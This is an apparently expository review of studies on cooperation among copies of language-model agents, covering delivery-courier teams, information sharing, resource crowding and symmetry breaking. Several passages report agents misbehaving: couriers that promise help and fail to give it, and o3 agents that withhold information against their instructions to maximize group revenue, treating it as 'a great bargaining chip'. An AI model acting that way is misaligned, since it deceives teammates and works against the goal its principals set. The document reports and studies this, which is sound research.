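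The lone courier's profit supplies *a*, which seems to solve the problem. With the means from the first table, seven outsiders lower profit from $17.4 to $10.0, so each costs $1.06. Seven teammates lower it to $8.1, so each costs $1.33. Couriers in pairs, with one teammate and six outsiders, should then make

$17.4 − $1.33 − 6 × $1.06 = $9.7,

and couriers in fours should make $9.2. The actual figures were $12.2 and $7.2. The first teammate evidently does more good than the formula allows and the next two do more harm, or else outsiders matter differently when they are organized into teams. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

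The recovery in earnings from teams of four to a single team of eight is ambiguous in the same way. GPT-5's couriers may have earned more in the team of eight because each had seven potential helpers instead of three, or because no rival team was left. If the instructions tell teams to compete, removing the last rival could change how couriers choose orders, regardless of what they say to one another.

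Several further runs would separate these effects:

- Teams of two and four with nobody else in the city (1×2 and 1×4) would change team size without any outsiders.
- Two or four separate couriers (2×1 and 4×1) would show how quickly profit falls as competitors arrive.
- One pair among six separate couriers would show whether a pair earns less when the outsiders also have partners.
- Pairs who can talk but can't take over orders or recharge scooters would separate the value of information from the value of help.
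- Eight couriers with 80 open orders in the pool would give each courier as many orders as a lone one has.
- One program directing all eight would show what the fleet could earn if a single decision-maker assigned the orders.

The run with 80 orders might not isolate the effect of competition, because a larger pool of orders would also change how couriers behave. *SimWorld* varied the number of orders in its delivery task and found that when orders were plentiful, agents made fewer pickups and deliveries, chose to do nothing more often, and shared more of the deliveries they did make.

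In later work with newer models and a shared computing budget, Paliskara and colleagues compared teams of several sizes with two single-agent baselines. Their peer-to-peer teams scored below both baselines at eight and sixteen users.

### How much depends on the program around the model

The scores in the first table are now historical. They also come from one agent program, and changing that program can alter profit as much as changing the team.

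Mao and colleagues tested this with lone couriers on the same map. Without a prompt to write a plan at each step, GPT-5's profit fell from $27.3 to $8.6 an hour, and Claude's fell from $31.7 to $19.2. In another test, each model first worked for four hours and wrote notes on what it had learned, then used those notes in the measured shift. With the better of two note-taking methods, GPT-5's profit rose to $36.2 an hour and Claude's to $44.5. Qwen-72B hardly benefited from either method.

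*AgentSpec* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that lets researchers swap an agent's memory or reasoning method while keeping the rest of the program the same. DeliveryBench was one of its four tests. With GPT-5 mini and a common method that alternates reasoning with action, a courier with a simple memory of past steps made $8.54 an hour. A memory that also stored summaries and general lessons raised this to $30.67. With a method that writes a full plan before acting, the same change in memory raised profit from $6.18 to $26.78.

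In DeliveryBench's team experiment, the largest gap between two structures for any one model is $13.0, between Claude's pairs and its team of eight. Both memory gains are larger, at $22.1 and $20.6. The comparison is rough because GPT-5 mini wasn't among the original seven models and Chen and colleagues used one-hour shifts. Their figures are averages of three runs, and they say chance may have affected some individual results.

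They also describe two moments that help explain the gains. In one, a courier with the simple memory had four minutes left on an order it hadn't yet collected. It worked out that the restaurant was 3.7 minutes away and set off, ignoring the further 3.9 minutes to the customer. Its memory had filled the model's text with repeated copies of old instructions and maps. In the other, a courier whose memory held short summaries had the food in its bag, 16 minutes left and 2 per cent battery. It calculated that charging would take 7.7 minutes and the ride about four, so it went to the charger first.

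Chen and colleagues ran DeliveryBench only with single couriers. Some used "multi-agent" reasoning, in which several copies of a model debate one courier's next move, but no second courier competed for the order or the charger. A memory that helps a courier keep track of its own deadline might also help it remember a promise to a teammate, so larger teams might do better with it than they did in 2025. No later test of the four team structures with better memory or newer models appears to have been published.

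## Do larger teams communicate and help more?

Couriers in larger DeliveryBench teams sent more messages and help requests, but even the largest team communicated only occasionally. The extra contact didn't raise profit, and pairs earned more on average than teams of four or eight.

Mao and colleagues describe two ways help failed. Some couriers overreacted to a teammate's request and abandoned their own deliveries. Others promised help and didn't give it, which left both couriers stalled. The researchers write that this happened "often" but don't count either failure, so readers can't check whether failed help explains why teams of four earned so much less than pairs.

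The closest measure to a count of communication and help is a cooperation score from 0 to 10, which GPT-4o gave to a sample of the couriers' decisions. GPT-4o's instructions list offering help, asking for help and changing plans to support others as signs of cooperation. They don't cover whether the help arrived, so a courier could score well by promising help it didn't give.

A larger team doesn't necessarily mean more work for each helper. If every courier needs one rescue an hour and one teammate answers each request, each courier performs an average of one rescue an hour, whether the team has two members or eight. But a courier receives one request an hour in a team of two and seven in a team of eight. Each time, it has to decide whether to go or leave the job to someone else. Copies of one model may all decide the same way, so several could set off for the same flat scooter, or none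 might go.

### When a rescue pays

The value of help depends on what the teammate would do without it. Suppose agent A's scooter goes flat 900 metres from a customer. A is carrying the customer's meal, a $9.42 order due in five minutes, and has 80 per cent of its stamina left. Agent B is 360 metres away with a spare battery pack that cost $10. This example is invented but uses DeliveryBench's speeds, prices and penalties.

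| What A does | Time to reach the customer | Stamina needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes the scooter at 1.5 m/s | 10 min | 90% | A collapses 100 m short |
| Leaves the scooter and walks at 2 m/s | 7.5 min | 72% | The meal is 2.5 minutes late |
| Waits for B's battery, then rides at 6 m/s | 3.5 min | 9% | The meal is on time |

Pushing is the worst choice. A collapses after nearly nine minutes, then loses $5 and 30 minutes in hospital. By then the wage has probably fallen to the minimum of $2.83, and a poor rating costs another $2. With B's help, A could earn the full $9.42 and a $3 bonus, which would leave it $16.59 and about 35 minutes better off. At the best lone model's rate of about $0.50 a minute, the time is worth another $17.70, so the rescue is worth about $34 to A.

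B gives up the $10 battery, two minutes of riding there and back ($1) and $1.44 worth of charge. That adds up to $12.44, so the team gains about $22.

The case for help is weaker if A would have walked. Lateness costs A at most $11.59 on this order, and the four extra minutes cost $2. If this is A's last order of the shift, B's help pays only if lateness would cost A more than $10.44, which is close to that maximum. Earlier in the shift the battery is worth more, because A would otherwise have to go back for a flat scooter.

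If the detour also makes a similar order of B's late, the team can lose another $11.59, which raises the cost of the rescue to about $24. This is still less than the $34 that A loses by collapsing, so a courier that drops its own delivery to help isn't always making a mistake, though it is if A could have walked its last order to the door.

B gets none of the gain if the couriers keep their own earnings. Write *G* for what A gains and *c* for what B spends. The rescue pays the team when *G* > *c*. It pays a self-interested B only when

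*pG* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that B will later need the same rescue and get it. Here *p* must exceed 12.44/34.28, or 36 per cent. Broken promises lower *p*, so in a team where they are common, a self-interested courier has less reason to help. If A and B pooled their earnings equally, each would gain about $11 and B wouldn't need to expect anything in return.

B would spend less by taking over A's order than by bringing A a battery. It can ride to A, collect the meal and deliver it in 3.5 minutes, using $2.52 of charge. If the wage goes to whoever delivers, B makes $9.90, far more than it usually earns in that time. A loses the order but can then walk to a charger without a deadline. If the wage stays with A, B loses $4.27 in time and charge.

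A broken promise can do more harm than a refusal. If B refuses, A can start walking at once and arrive 2.5 minutes late. If B accepts but forgets, and A waits five minutes before setting off, the meal is 7.5 minutes late.

Mao and colleagues found that the weaker models spent more on hospital stays and more often walked or pushed their scooters. Couriers running these models have the most to gain from being rescued. But their teammates are copies of the same weak model, so they may be bad at rescues too.

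### How often couriers share orders

Cooperation was also rare in the delivery task in *SimWorld*, where 20 copies of one model acted as couriers and bid for orders. A courier could publish an order it had won, and another courier could meet it at an agreed point to share the delivery. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the number of shared orders over three runs, and the mean profit for comparison.

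| Model | Orders shared | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.3 ± 8.4 | 69.1 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 7.3 ± 8.4 | 21.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.7 ± 1.3 | 42.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.3 ± 0.5 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.3 ± 0.5 | 24.7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.7 ± 0.5 | 43.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.7 ± 0.5 | 28.7 |
| QwQ | 0.3 ± 0.5 | 17.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 |

The counts appear to be totals for all 20 couriers, so even Claude's team shared only about one order for every two couriers. Sharing was not closely related to profit. DeepSeek-V3 earned as much as Claude but shared a fifth as often, while DeepSeek-Prover-V2 shared three times as often as DeepSeek-V3 and earned less than a third as much.

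The two highest averages probably each depend on a single run. If the counts are whole numbers, the only three counts that fit Claude's mean and standard deviation are 6, 7 and 21, and the only three that fit DeepSeek-Prover-V2's are 2, 3 and 17. Something in one run of each model set off a burst of sharing that didn't happen in the other two.

When orders were plentiful, couriers may have shared more to save energy, as *SimWorld* suggests. They were also idle more often, so they gave up less by helping. This fits the rescue calculation, in which the team loses most from help when B has an urgent order of its own. But every run in the table had 20 couriers, so these runs can't show whether a smaller fleet would have shared more or less.

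### Withholding help that costs nothing

A courier that ignores a request may be protecting its own income. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, removed this motive by letting models help at no loss to themselves, and some still didn't help.

Ten copies of one model work at a fictional company for 20 rounds. The company has 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, and each agent starts with different ones. An agent always has two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces. A public directory lists who holds each piece. Agents can request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as often as they like. Information is non-rival, so agents keep the pieces they send.

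Each finished task earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it. The instructions tell every agent to maximize the revenue of the whole group,

*W* = *R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*₁₀,

where *R*ᵢ is the revenue of agent *i*. Sending a piece doesn't change the sender's own revenue, but it can raise *W*. A selfish agent would therefore have no reason either to send or to refuse, while an agent that follows its instructions should always send.

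Yadav and colleagues wrote a simple script to find out how much the group could achieve. The script requests every missing piece, answers every request truthfully and submits each task as soon as it can. A task takes two rounds, so ten agents with two tasks each should finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. The script averaged 204 because pieces spread through the group, so agents already had some of the pieces they needed.

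Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the script's total, with 79 per cent. OpenAI's o3 reached 17 per cent, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50. Across the eight models, the correlation between general ability and tasks finished was only 0.16. Eight models are too few to rule out a strong relationship in either direction, but the results show that a more capable model doesn't always perform better in a team.

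### Unwilling or unable?

A low total could mean that agents won't share or that they can't organize their work. To separate these causes, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. With automatic requests, the program requests every missing piece and the agents decide whether to send it. With automatic replies, the program answers every request and the agents decide what to request. In both cases, the agents still have to submit their own tasks. The table gives finished tasks as a percentage of the script's total.

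| Model | Normal run | Automatic requests | Automatic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash shares readily but does badly unless the program makes its requests for it. The opposite problem affects o3, o3-mini and GPT-5 mini, which finish more than 90 per cent of the script's total when the program does the sharing for them. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these three models understand the job but withhold information.

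The evidence that agents withhold information or use it as leverage is strongest for o3. A search of the private notes that agents wrote before acting found phrases about this in 39 per cent of o3's notes and in none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude's. One o3 agent wrote that a piece of information would be "a great bargaining chip", although the game has no trading and the agents all have the same goal. GPT-5 mini also wrote about trades, and it answered only 45 per cent of requests in the normal run.

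The explanation fits o3-mini poorly. It answered 95 per cent of requests in the normal run, and only 0.1 per cent of its notes contained phrases of this kind. Automating the requests should have made its job easier, yet its output fell by two-thirds. Its agents also submitted only 61 per cent of the tasks for which they already had every piece, down from 95 per cent, which a refusal to share can't explain. The automatic requests may have confused or distracted the model, so its score in this test probably isn't a reliable measure of willingness to share.

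### What makes agents help more

Yadav and colleagues tried three remedies. One added rules to the instructions telling agents to request what they need, send what others request, and submit tasks as soon as they can. Another paid the sender $1,000, a tenth of the value of a task, for each piece it shared. The third hid the agents' revenues from one another, and also hid public system messages and each agent's memory of its own private notes. The table gives the change in finished tasks compared with the normal run.

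| Model | Explicit rules | Payment for sharing | Hidden revenues |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +83% | +191% | +22% |
| GPT-5 mini | +99% | +75% | +49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +78% | +47% | +26% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | +64% | +20% | +114% |
| o3-mini | +25% | +20% | +29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +21% | +10% | +4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2% | +1% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +6% | −5% | −15% |

Payment nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100, which supports the view that o3 had been withholding information on purpose. But GPT-5 mini and o3-mini, the other two models that supposedly did this, gained more from the rules than from the payment. They may have failed to infer that maximizing the group's revenue meant answering every request. The rules also tell agents how to ask and when to submit, so a gain from the rules doesn't show which problem the rules solved.

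Hiding revenues helped some models and hurt Claude. This remedy removed three things at once, so the gains don't prove that comparing revenues had made the agents competitive. GPT-4.1 mini's large percentage gain was from only 12 tasks to 25.

A small payment could work here because sharing cost the sender nothing. In DeliveryBench, a payment would have to cover the helper's expenses, which were more than $12 in the rescue above.

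Agents also help less when they have less time. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, found that agents did favors for a partner on 86 per cent of tasks when they had 15 turns, 43 per cent with eight and none with four. An explicit instruction to help raised the rate at four turns to 87 per cent, so four turns were enough to do a favor, and the agents had stopped helping because they put their own work first. DeliveryBench couriers have 300 calls for a whole shift, and some of them may ignore requests for the same reason. If so, an instruction that says when to help could be more useful than a larger team.

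### What changes as the group grows

When Yadav and colleagues doubled the group from ten agents to 20, most models communicated more, and six of the eight finished fewer tasks per agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro agents went from about 50 messages each to 63, while their finished tasks fell from 16.1 each to 14.6. Claude's agents went from about 46 messages each to 60, and from 13.2 tasks to 10.2. DeepSeek-R1 did worst, as its 20 agents together finished slightly fewer tasks than ten had.

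A larger group needs some of the extra messages even when no agent makes a mistake. The script, which coordinates perfectly, went from 7.7 to 11.5 messages per task as the group grew.

It is unclear whether agents in the larger group were also less willing to help. The reported share of requests they answered fell for every model (from 88 to 75 per cent for Claude). But for all eight models and the script, the share with 20 agents is 85 per cent of the share with ten, to within rounding. Nine separate measurements would almost never all fall by the same proportion, so the larger group's figures may be the smaller group's multiplied by 0.85.

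A second reported decline is also misleading. Yadav and colleagues write that Gemini 2.5 Pro's efficiency fell from 99.8 to 73.2 per cent, but the two figures measure different things. The first is the share of completable tasks that its agents submitted. The second equals the 293 tasks they finished divided by a maximum of 400. By the second measure, the ten-agent group scored 80.5 per cent, so the actual fall is about seven points.

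*CollabSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) varied group size in two games from earlier studies of human teams. In Shape Factory, each agent can make one shape cheaply but receives orders for other shapes, so it has to trade. With standard instructions, the average wealth of GPT-5.5 agents rose from 335 in the smallest group to 395 in a group of ten, and that of Claude 4.6 Sonnet agents rose from 285 to 332. But the share of agents that filled all their orders fell from 33 per cent to 10 per cent for both models.

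These percentages correspond to very few agents. Chen and colleagues list the smallest group as having four members, but a group of four can't produce a figure of 33 per cent, so it probably had six. If so, two agents out of six filled all their orders, compared with one out of ten. The figures for the two other models, Llama 4 and Qwen3.6, are even less reliable. Their average wealth under standard instructions is identical in all five versions of the game, which suggests a copying error.

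In Chen and colleagues' data, Claude's agents sent 7.7 messages per accepted trade in the smallest group and 2.0 in the group of ten, and GPT-5.5's ratio also fell. At least for trades, this is the opposite of their conclusion that larger groups need more communication for each unit of progress. In the logs, some agents seem to have stopped coordinating altogether. One agent in a group of ten described the team as "active but fragmented", while another gave up trading and made five kinds of shape for itself.

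In the other game, DayTrader, agents divide their money between private investments and a group pot, which earns more but splits its returns equally. Some agents received advice based on research into human collaboration, such as to keep track of what their teammates know. With this advice, the share of investments that agents made in the pot fell from 83 per cent in a group of three to 64 per cent in a group of nine for Claude, from 83 to 13 per cent for Llama, and from 57 per cent to zero for Qwen. GPT-5.5's agents hardly used the pot in either group.

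This fall could reflect a weaker incentive to contribute rather than harder coordination. If the pot multiplies each dollar by *k* and splits the result among *n* agents, a contributor gets back *k*/*n* dollars per dollar contributed. If *k* stays fixed, the return in a group of nine is a third of the return in a group of three. In a larger group, a selfish agent therefore has more reason to keep its money, however well the members understand one another.

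DayTrader also shows that total messages can be a poor measure of how much agents communicate. Claude's agents with the collaboration advice sent 30 messages in the group of three and 63 in the group of nine, but messages per agent fell from ten to seven. Messages per agent were lower in the group of nine for all four models, with and without the advice.

### Does a rival team make teammates more helpful?

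DeliveryBench's pairs face three other teams, while the team of eight has no rivals. If competition with outsiders makes teammates more willing to help, that could be one reason pairs do well.

Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, tested a version of this idea with six copies of one model. The copies played the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The prompts called the choices "action a" and "action b" so that the word "cooperate" wouldn't influence the models.

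The experiment compared three tournaments and ran each five times for each of three small open models:

- **Repeated play:** each agent met all five others, usually for several rounds, and tried to get the highest personal score.
- **Rivalry:** the agents formed two teams of three, met only members of the other team, and tried to get the highest team score.
- **Both:** the agents formed the same two teams but met everyone, and tried to get the highest team and personal scores.

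The models Qwen3 and Phi-4 cooperated most in the tournament that combined repeated play with rivalry, both on average and in the first round of a match, when an agent couldn't yet identify its opponent. The third model, Cogito, cooperated most under rivalry alone. Tonini and Galke suspect that it didn't understand the game as well as the other two.

The result is weak evidence that rivalry itself made teammates more cooperative, because the agents' goal changed along with the tournament. A team gets 6 points when two teammates both cooperate, 5 when one defects, and 2 when both defect. An agent that wants a high team score should therefore cooperate with its teammates even if no other team exists. The average also includes matches between members of opposing teams, which made up nine of the fifteen matches in the combined tournament. A fairer test would give agents the same team goal with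 and without a second team, and count only the matches between teammates.

Competition can also do harm. *The Energy Society* (2026), a study of agents that must compete to survive, cites an experiment in which debating agents under similar elimination pressure competed too hard and did worse at the task. In DeliveryBench, teams of four still had a rival and earned less on average than the team of eight, which had none. Any cooperation that rivalry added within the teams of four was not enough to make up the difference.

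## Why do identical agents choose the same resource at the same time?

Copies of one model tend to choose the same resource because they read nearly the same text, as couriers A and B did at the street corner. Their choices can clash even when each is sensible on its own.

Suppose eight couriers stand in the middle of a city with 24 free chargers, all equally near. Each needs five minutes of charging.

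| How the couriers choose | Chargers in use | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| All follow one rule, such as "take the lowest-numbered charger" | 1 | 17.5 minutes |
| Each picks at random | 6.9 on average | 44 seconds |
| They agree on a different charger for each | 8 | none |

If eight couriers each choose one of 24 chargers at random, the probability that they all miss a particular charger is (23/24)⁸, or 0.711, so they use an average of 24 × (1 − 0.711) = 6.9 chargers. Eight couriers make 28 pairs, all of which clash under the common rule, but with random choice each pair has a 1-in-24 chance of picking the same charger. Each clash adds five minutes of waiting, so random choice causes an average of 5.8 minutes of waiting in total, or 44 seconds per courier.

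Copies of a language model usually fall between the first two rows. If each copy picks charger *j* with probability *q*<sub>j</sub>, two copies clash with probability Σ*q*<sub>j</sub>², and the average wait is 17.5 × Σ*q*<sub>j</sub>² minutes. A little randomness doesn't help much, because if a model picks a favourite charger 80 per cent of the time and spreads its other choices evenly, the average wait is still 11.2 minutes.

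Symmetry breaking is anything that leads identical agents to choose different actions. Agents can choose at random, but eight random choices all differ only 27 per cent of the time. Giving each agent something different to read can work every time. If the couriers are numbered from 1 to 8, they can all follow the same rule, "take the charger with your number", and fill eight chargers.

### Two servers and a hidden recovery

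Ezaki and colleagues tested whether current models spread out, using two simulated servers in place of chargers. Sixteen agents each had one job and four rounds to finish it. In every round, each agent chose server A, server B or waiting. When a server received more requests than it could handle, a lottery decided which agents succeeded, and the rest had to try again. The researchers told each agent to complete its own job and didn't mention the group's total.

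In a preliminary test, server A could handle six jobs a round and server B could handle two. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and saw how many requests each server had received in the previous round. In each of the 12 groups, all 16 agents first chose A. The ten that failed then all switched to B, which had been idle, and the eight still waiting all went back to A. Jobs waited 1.25 rounds on average, compared with 0.83 when the researchers hid the request counts. If the agents had filled both servers every round, the average would have been 0.5.

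In the main experiment, A was out of service for only the first two rounds. The status report was always two rounds old, so it still listed A as unavailable after A had recovered. In one version of the task, a 69-word note explaining that A might recover cut Luna's missed deadlines from 61 to 7 per cent, while a reminder of rules the agents already had cut them only to 52 per cent.

To study crowding separately from discovery, Ezaki and colleagues had a program make the choices in the first three rounds. It sent every agent to B twice, then sent one agent to A and the rest to B. That left nine unfinished jobs and one round. The nine agents read identical text, which in half of the runs included a record that A had just served a request. When the text included both this record and the note about recovery, all nine agents running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 chose A in each of the 24 groups.

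### Why nine good choices complete six jobs

If *m* agents choose A and *b* choose B, the servers complete

min(*m*, 6) + min(*b*, 2)

jobs. When all nine choose A, this is 6 + 0 = 6. If seven choose A and two choose B, or six choose A and three choose B, it is 8.

When all the agents chose A, each had a 6-in-9 chance of success. Any one of them could have done better for itself by going to B alone, where it would have been certain to succeed. The agents hadn't been told how many competitors were left, but this wasn't the main obstacle. When Ezaki and colleagues added the number, Haiku still chose A every time, and Luna moved towards A with one layout of the status report and away from it with another.

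Nine identical agents that read the same text and can't see one another's choices each choose A independently with the same probability, *p*. Moving one agent from B to A gains a job if at most five of the other eight are at A. It loses a job if seven or eight of them are, because the move leaves a place at B empty. The average number of jobs is highest when the gain and the loss are equally likely. This happens when *p* is about 0.741, and each then has a probability of about 34 per cent.

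| Agents choosing A | Probability at *p* = 0.741 | Jobs completed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6.7% | 6 |
| 8 | 21.2% | 7 |
| 6 or 7 | 53.8% | 8 |
| 5 | 12.7% | 7 |
| 4 or fewer | 5.6% | 6 or fewer |

The average is 7.40 jobs. No group of independent, identical agents can average more, because the number of agents at A varies by chance even when *p* is ideal. To complete eight jobs every time, the agents would need different instructions, different information, or a way to see what others had chosen.

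Ezaki and colleagues then gave five models the same final round, with 24 groups of nine for each model. Haiku, Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together sent 859 of their 864 requests to A (Opus refused to answer four times), and each model completed an average of 6.00 to 6.04 jobs per group. Sol and Opus reasoned at a medium setting before answering, so some reasoning didn't prevent the crowding. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite crowded B, the smaller server, instead. It sent 147 of its 216 requests there and completed an average of 4.88 jobs per group.

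The loaded-die account fits the data well. The researchers estimated the probability of each choice from 11 groups, then predicted how many jobs a twelfth group would complete if its agents chose independently. Across the 34 conditions in which the agents' choices varied, the predicted and actual averages differed by 0.056 jobs.

### Giving each agent a different number

In the same study, Ezaki and colleagues tested symmetry breaking by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to each agent's text, with no instructions for using it. In some groups all nine agents had the same number, and in others each had a different one. Both arrangements used the same 24 numbers equally often, so only the grouping of the texts differed. The table gives the average number of jobs completed in the final round.

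| Model | No number | Same number | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

Giving agents in the same group different numbers brought Sol and Gemini close to the 7.40 limit. The overall share of requests going to A hardly changed (Sol sent 160 of 216 there when agents in a group shared a number and 158 when they didn't), so the gain came from how the choices were distributed within each group. Sharing a number hurt Sol because agents in the same group tended to make the same choice. Seven of its 24 groups sent most of their requests to B and completed only two to four jobs.

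Sol seems to have used its private number to randomize its choice. In a related test, it chose B in none of the 150 decisions where the number was below 0.7 and in 44 of the 66 where it was higher. This pattern sends roughly three-quarters of requests to A, which has three-quarters of the capacity. Ezaki and colleagues haven't yet tested whether Sol would change its cutoff if the capacities changed.

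Haiku ignored the numbers, and Luna used them in only four of 216 decisions. Unique numbers can therefore break the symmetry between identical agents, but only some models use them.

### Are simple, identical agents better when resources are scarce?

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, recommends identical agents where they might seem most dangerous. In the paper's experiment, seven agents repeatedly decide whether to use a resource that can serve *C* of them, where *C* ranges from one to six. If more than *C* agents try to use it, the resource is overloaded, and those agents each lose a point while the agents that held back each gain one. If *C* or fewer try, the agents that tried each gain a point and the others each lose one.

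The agents use very small models (GPT-2, OPT and Pythia, with 124 to 410 million parameters), which Johnson chose to represent software running inside cars and other devices. These models don't reason about the game. Each reads a string of recent demand figures, such as "3,1,2,4,", and predicts the next digit. A program adds up the probabilities of all digits from 0 to *C* to get a forecast *f*, the chance that there will be room. It then makes the agent try with probability

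*df* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*),

where *d* is the agent's disposition. At *d* = 1 the agent follows the forecast, and at *d* = 0 it does the opposite.

Johnson compares five levels of sophistication:

| Level | Models | Learn from results? | Form groups? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | identical | no | no |
| 2 | identical | yes | no |
| 3 | different | no | no |
| 4 | different | yes | no |
| 5 | different | yes | yes |

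The ranking reverses when the capacity-to-population ratio, here *C*/7, is near 0.5. Below that, level 1 has the fewest overloads and level 2 the most. Well above it, levels 4 and 5 hardly ever overload. At level 5, the agents usually settle into two opposing groups of three and one lone agent. Agents in a group tend to move together, so three may arrive at once, which exceeds a capacity of two but not a capacity of four. With a capacity of one, level 5 overloads in 91.5 per cent of rounds.

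Johnson concludes that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations "should run identical cheap firmware", while one with five stations should invest in different models that learn. The advice for five stations is based on simulations with real models, but the advice for two is based on an assumption, because no language model makes the decisions at level 1. Johnson calculates the level 1 results by assuming that each agent independently tries with probability *C*/*N*, where *N* is the number of agents.

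For seven cars and two stations, that probability is 2/7. The next table compares independent coins with two other ways identical cars might behave. It assumes that two cars can still charge when more than two arrive.

| Behavior of the seven cars | Rounds overloaded | Cars charged per round | Cars turned away per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent coins | 32% | 1.54 | 0.46 |
| All go together, in two rounds out of seven | 29% | 0.57 | 1.43 |
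| All go every round | 100% | 2.00 | 5.00 |

The first two rows have the same average demand and almost the same overload rate, but cars that move together charge about a third as often. Haiku's agents in the server experiment behaved like the third row, since all of them went to A whenever they knew it was working. The advice therefore supports using independent coin flips with the right probability, but gives little support for using copies of a language model. Setting that probability also requires knowing the capacity and the number of competitors, which Johnson withholds from the other agents. An expensive model could flip the same coin. Level 2's agents are also identical but learn from results, and they have the most overloads under scarcity, so being identical does not by itself prevent overloads.

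The ratio is also less useful when agents can choose among several resources. In Ezaki and colleagues' final round, the two servers could handle eight of nine jobs, a ratio of 0.89, but four models still wasted a quarter of the capacity. Queues could still form in DeliveryBench, even though it has three chargers per courier, a ratio well above any that Johnson tested.

### Do more capable models crowd more?

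*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) tested commercial models in a similar game and told them the capacity and the number of players. With four agents and room for two, larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5 per cent of rounds, and smaller models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku did so in 53.8 per cent. Agents that each decided by flipping a fair coin would overload it in 31.25 per cent.

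Mori and Johnson suggest that models which reason alike make correlated choices. If each of *N* agents tries with probability *p*, and any two agents' choices have correlation ρ, the variance of total demand is

*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ].

When agents' choices are correlated, total demand varies more around its average, so it exceeds capacity more often when average demand matches capacity. But agents can also overload a resource by trying to use it too often. Four independent agents that each try 74 per cent of the time would overload the resource as often as the larger models did. In a separate test with three agents and room for one, Mori and Johnson told every agent to be optimistic. The agents' choices were almost uncorrelated, but they overloaded the resource in 89 per cent of rounds because they nearly always tried to use it.

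The comparison between large and small models is weak evidence. Mori and Johnson warn that their 43 runs also varied the agents' personalities and the method of adding randomness. Their figures are also hard to reconcile. An overload requires at least three of the four agents, and overloads occurred in 72.5 per cent of rounds, so the average agent must have taken part in an overload in at least 54 per cent of rounds. Yet 19 of the 20 agents from the four-agent runs with larger models belong to a behavioral cluster of 42 agents who took part in overloads in an average of 21 per cent of rounds. Even if the other 23 agents in the cluster never took part in an overload, those 19 could have averaged no more than 46 per cent. The two results may come from different sets of runs.

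A better-controlled pilot study, *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026), used the Minority Game, in which an odd number of players choose between two sides and those on the less crowded side win. The 11 players were different mixtures of Gemini 3.1 Pro and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Winners gained a point and losers lost one. At most five players can win, so the average score is always negative. It would be −0.25 if every player chose a side by flipping a fair coin.

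| Pro agents among the 11 | Average score, Pro | Average score, Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | −0.26 |
| 1 | −0.13 | −0.25 |
| 2 | −0.26 | −0.24 |
| 3 | −0.27 | −0.24 |
| 6 | −0.46 | −0.13 |
| 11 | −0.40 | – |

A lone Pro agent did better than its rivals, though the gap was smaller than its standard error of 0.13. Two or three Pro agents had no advantage, and six did much worse than the Flash-Lite agents. Six agents are a majority of 11, so they lose whenever a shared habit leads them all to the same choice, whether or not the habit is clever.

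A group of 11 Pro agents also did worse than coin flips. The correlation between any two of them was only 0.16, but the formula above gives a variance 1 + 10 × 0.16 = 2.6 times that of independent players. In a large group, even a modest correlation between agents can therefore increase the variance substantially.

Chong and colleagues also gave every agent a private random number. Among six Pro agents, the correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.09, but they still did worse than Flash-Lite. Their choices were only weakly related to the numbers, so Pro seems to have relied on them less than Sol did in the server experiment. The pilot had one to three runs of each mixture, and the result for six Pro agents with private numbers comes from a single run.

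### Acting at once or in turn

Agents have a better chance of avoiding a clash when one can see what another has already done. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests this with the dining philosophers problem. Five philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbors, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the left fork first, every fork is taken and nobody can eat, which is called a deadlock.

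The table shows the share of runs that ended in deadlock when the five copies of a model acted simultaneously and when they acted in turn. It includes runs in which the agents failed to eat enough meals within 30 steps.

| Model | Simultaneously | In turn |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
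| Random choice | 13% | 0% |

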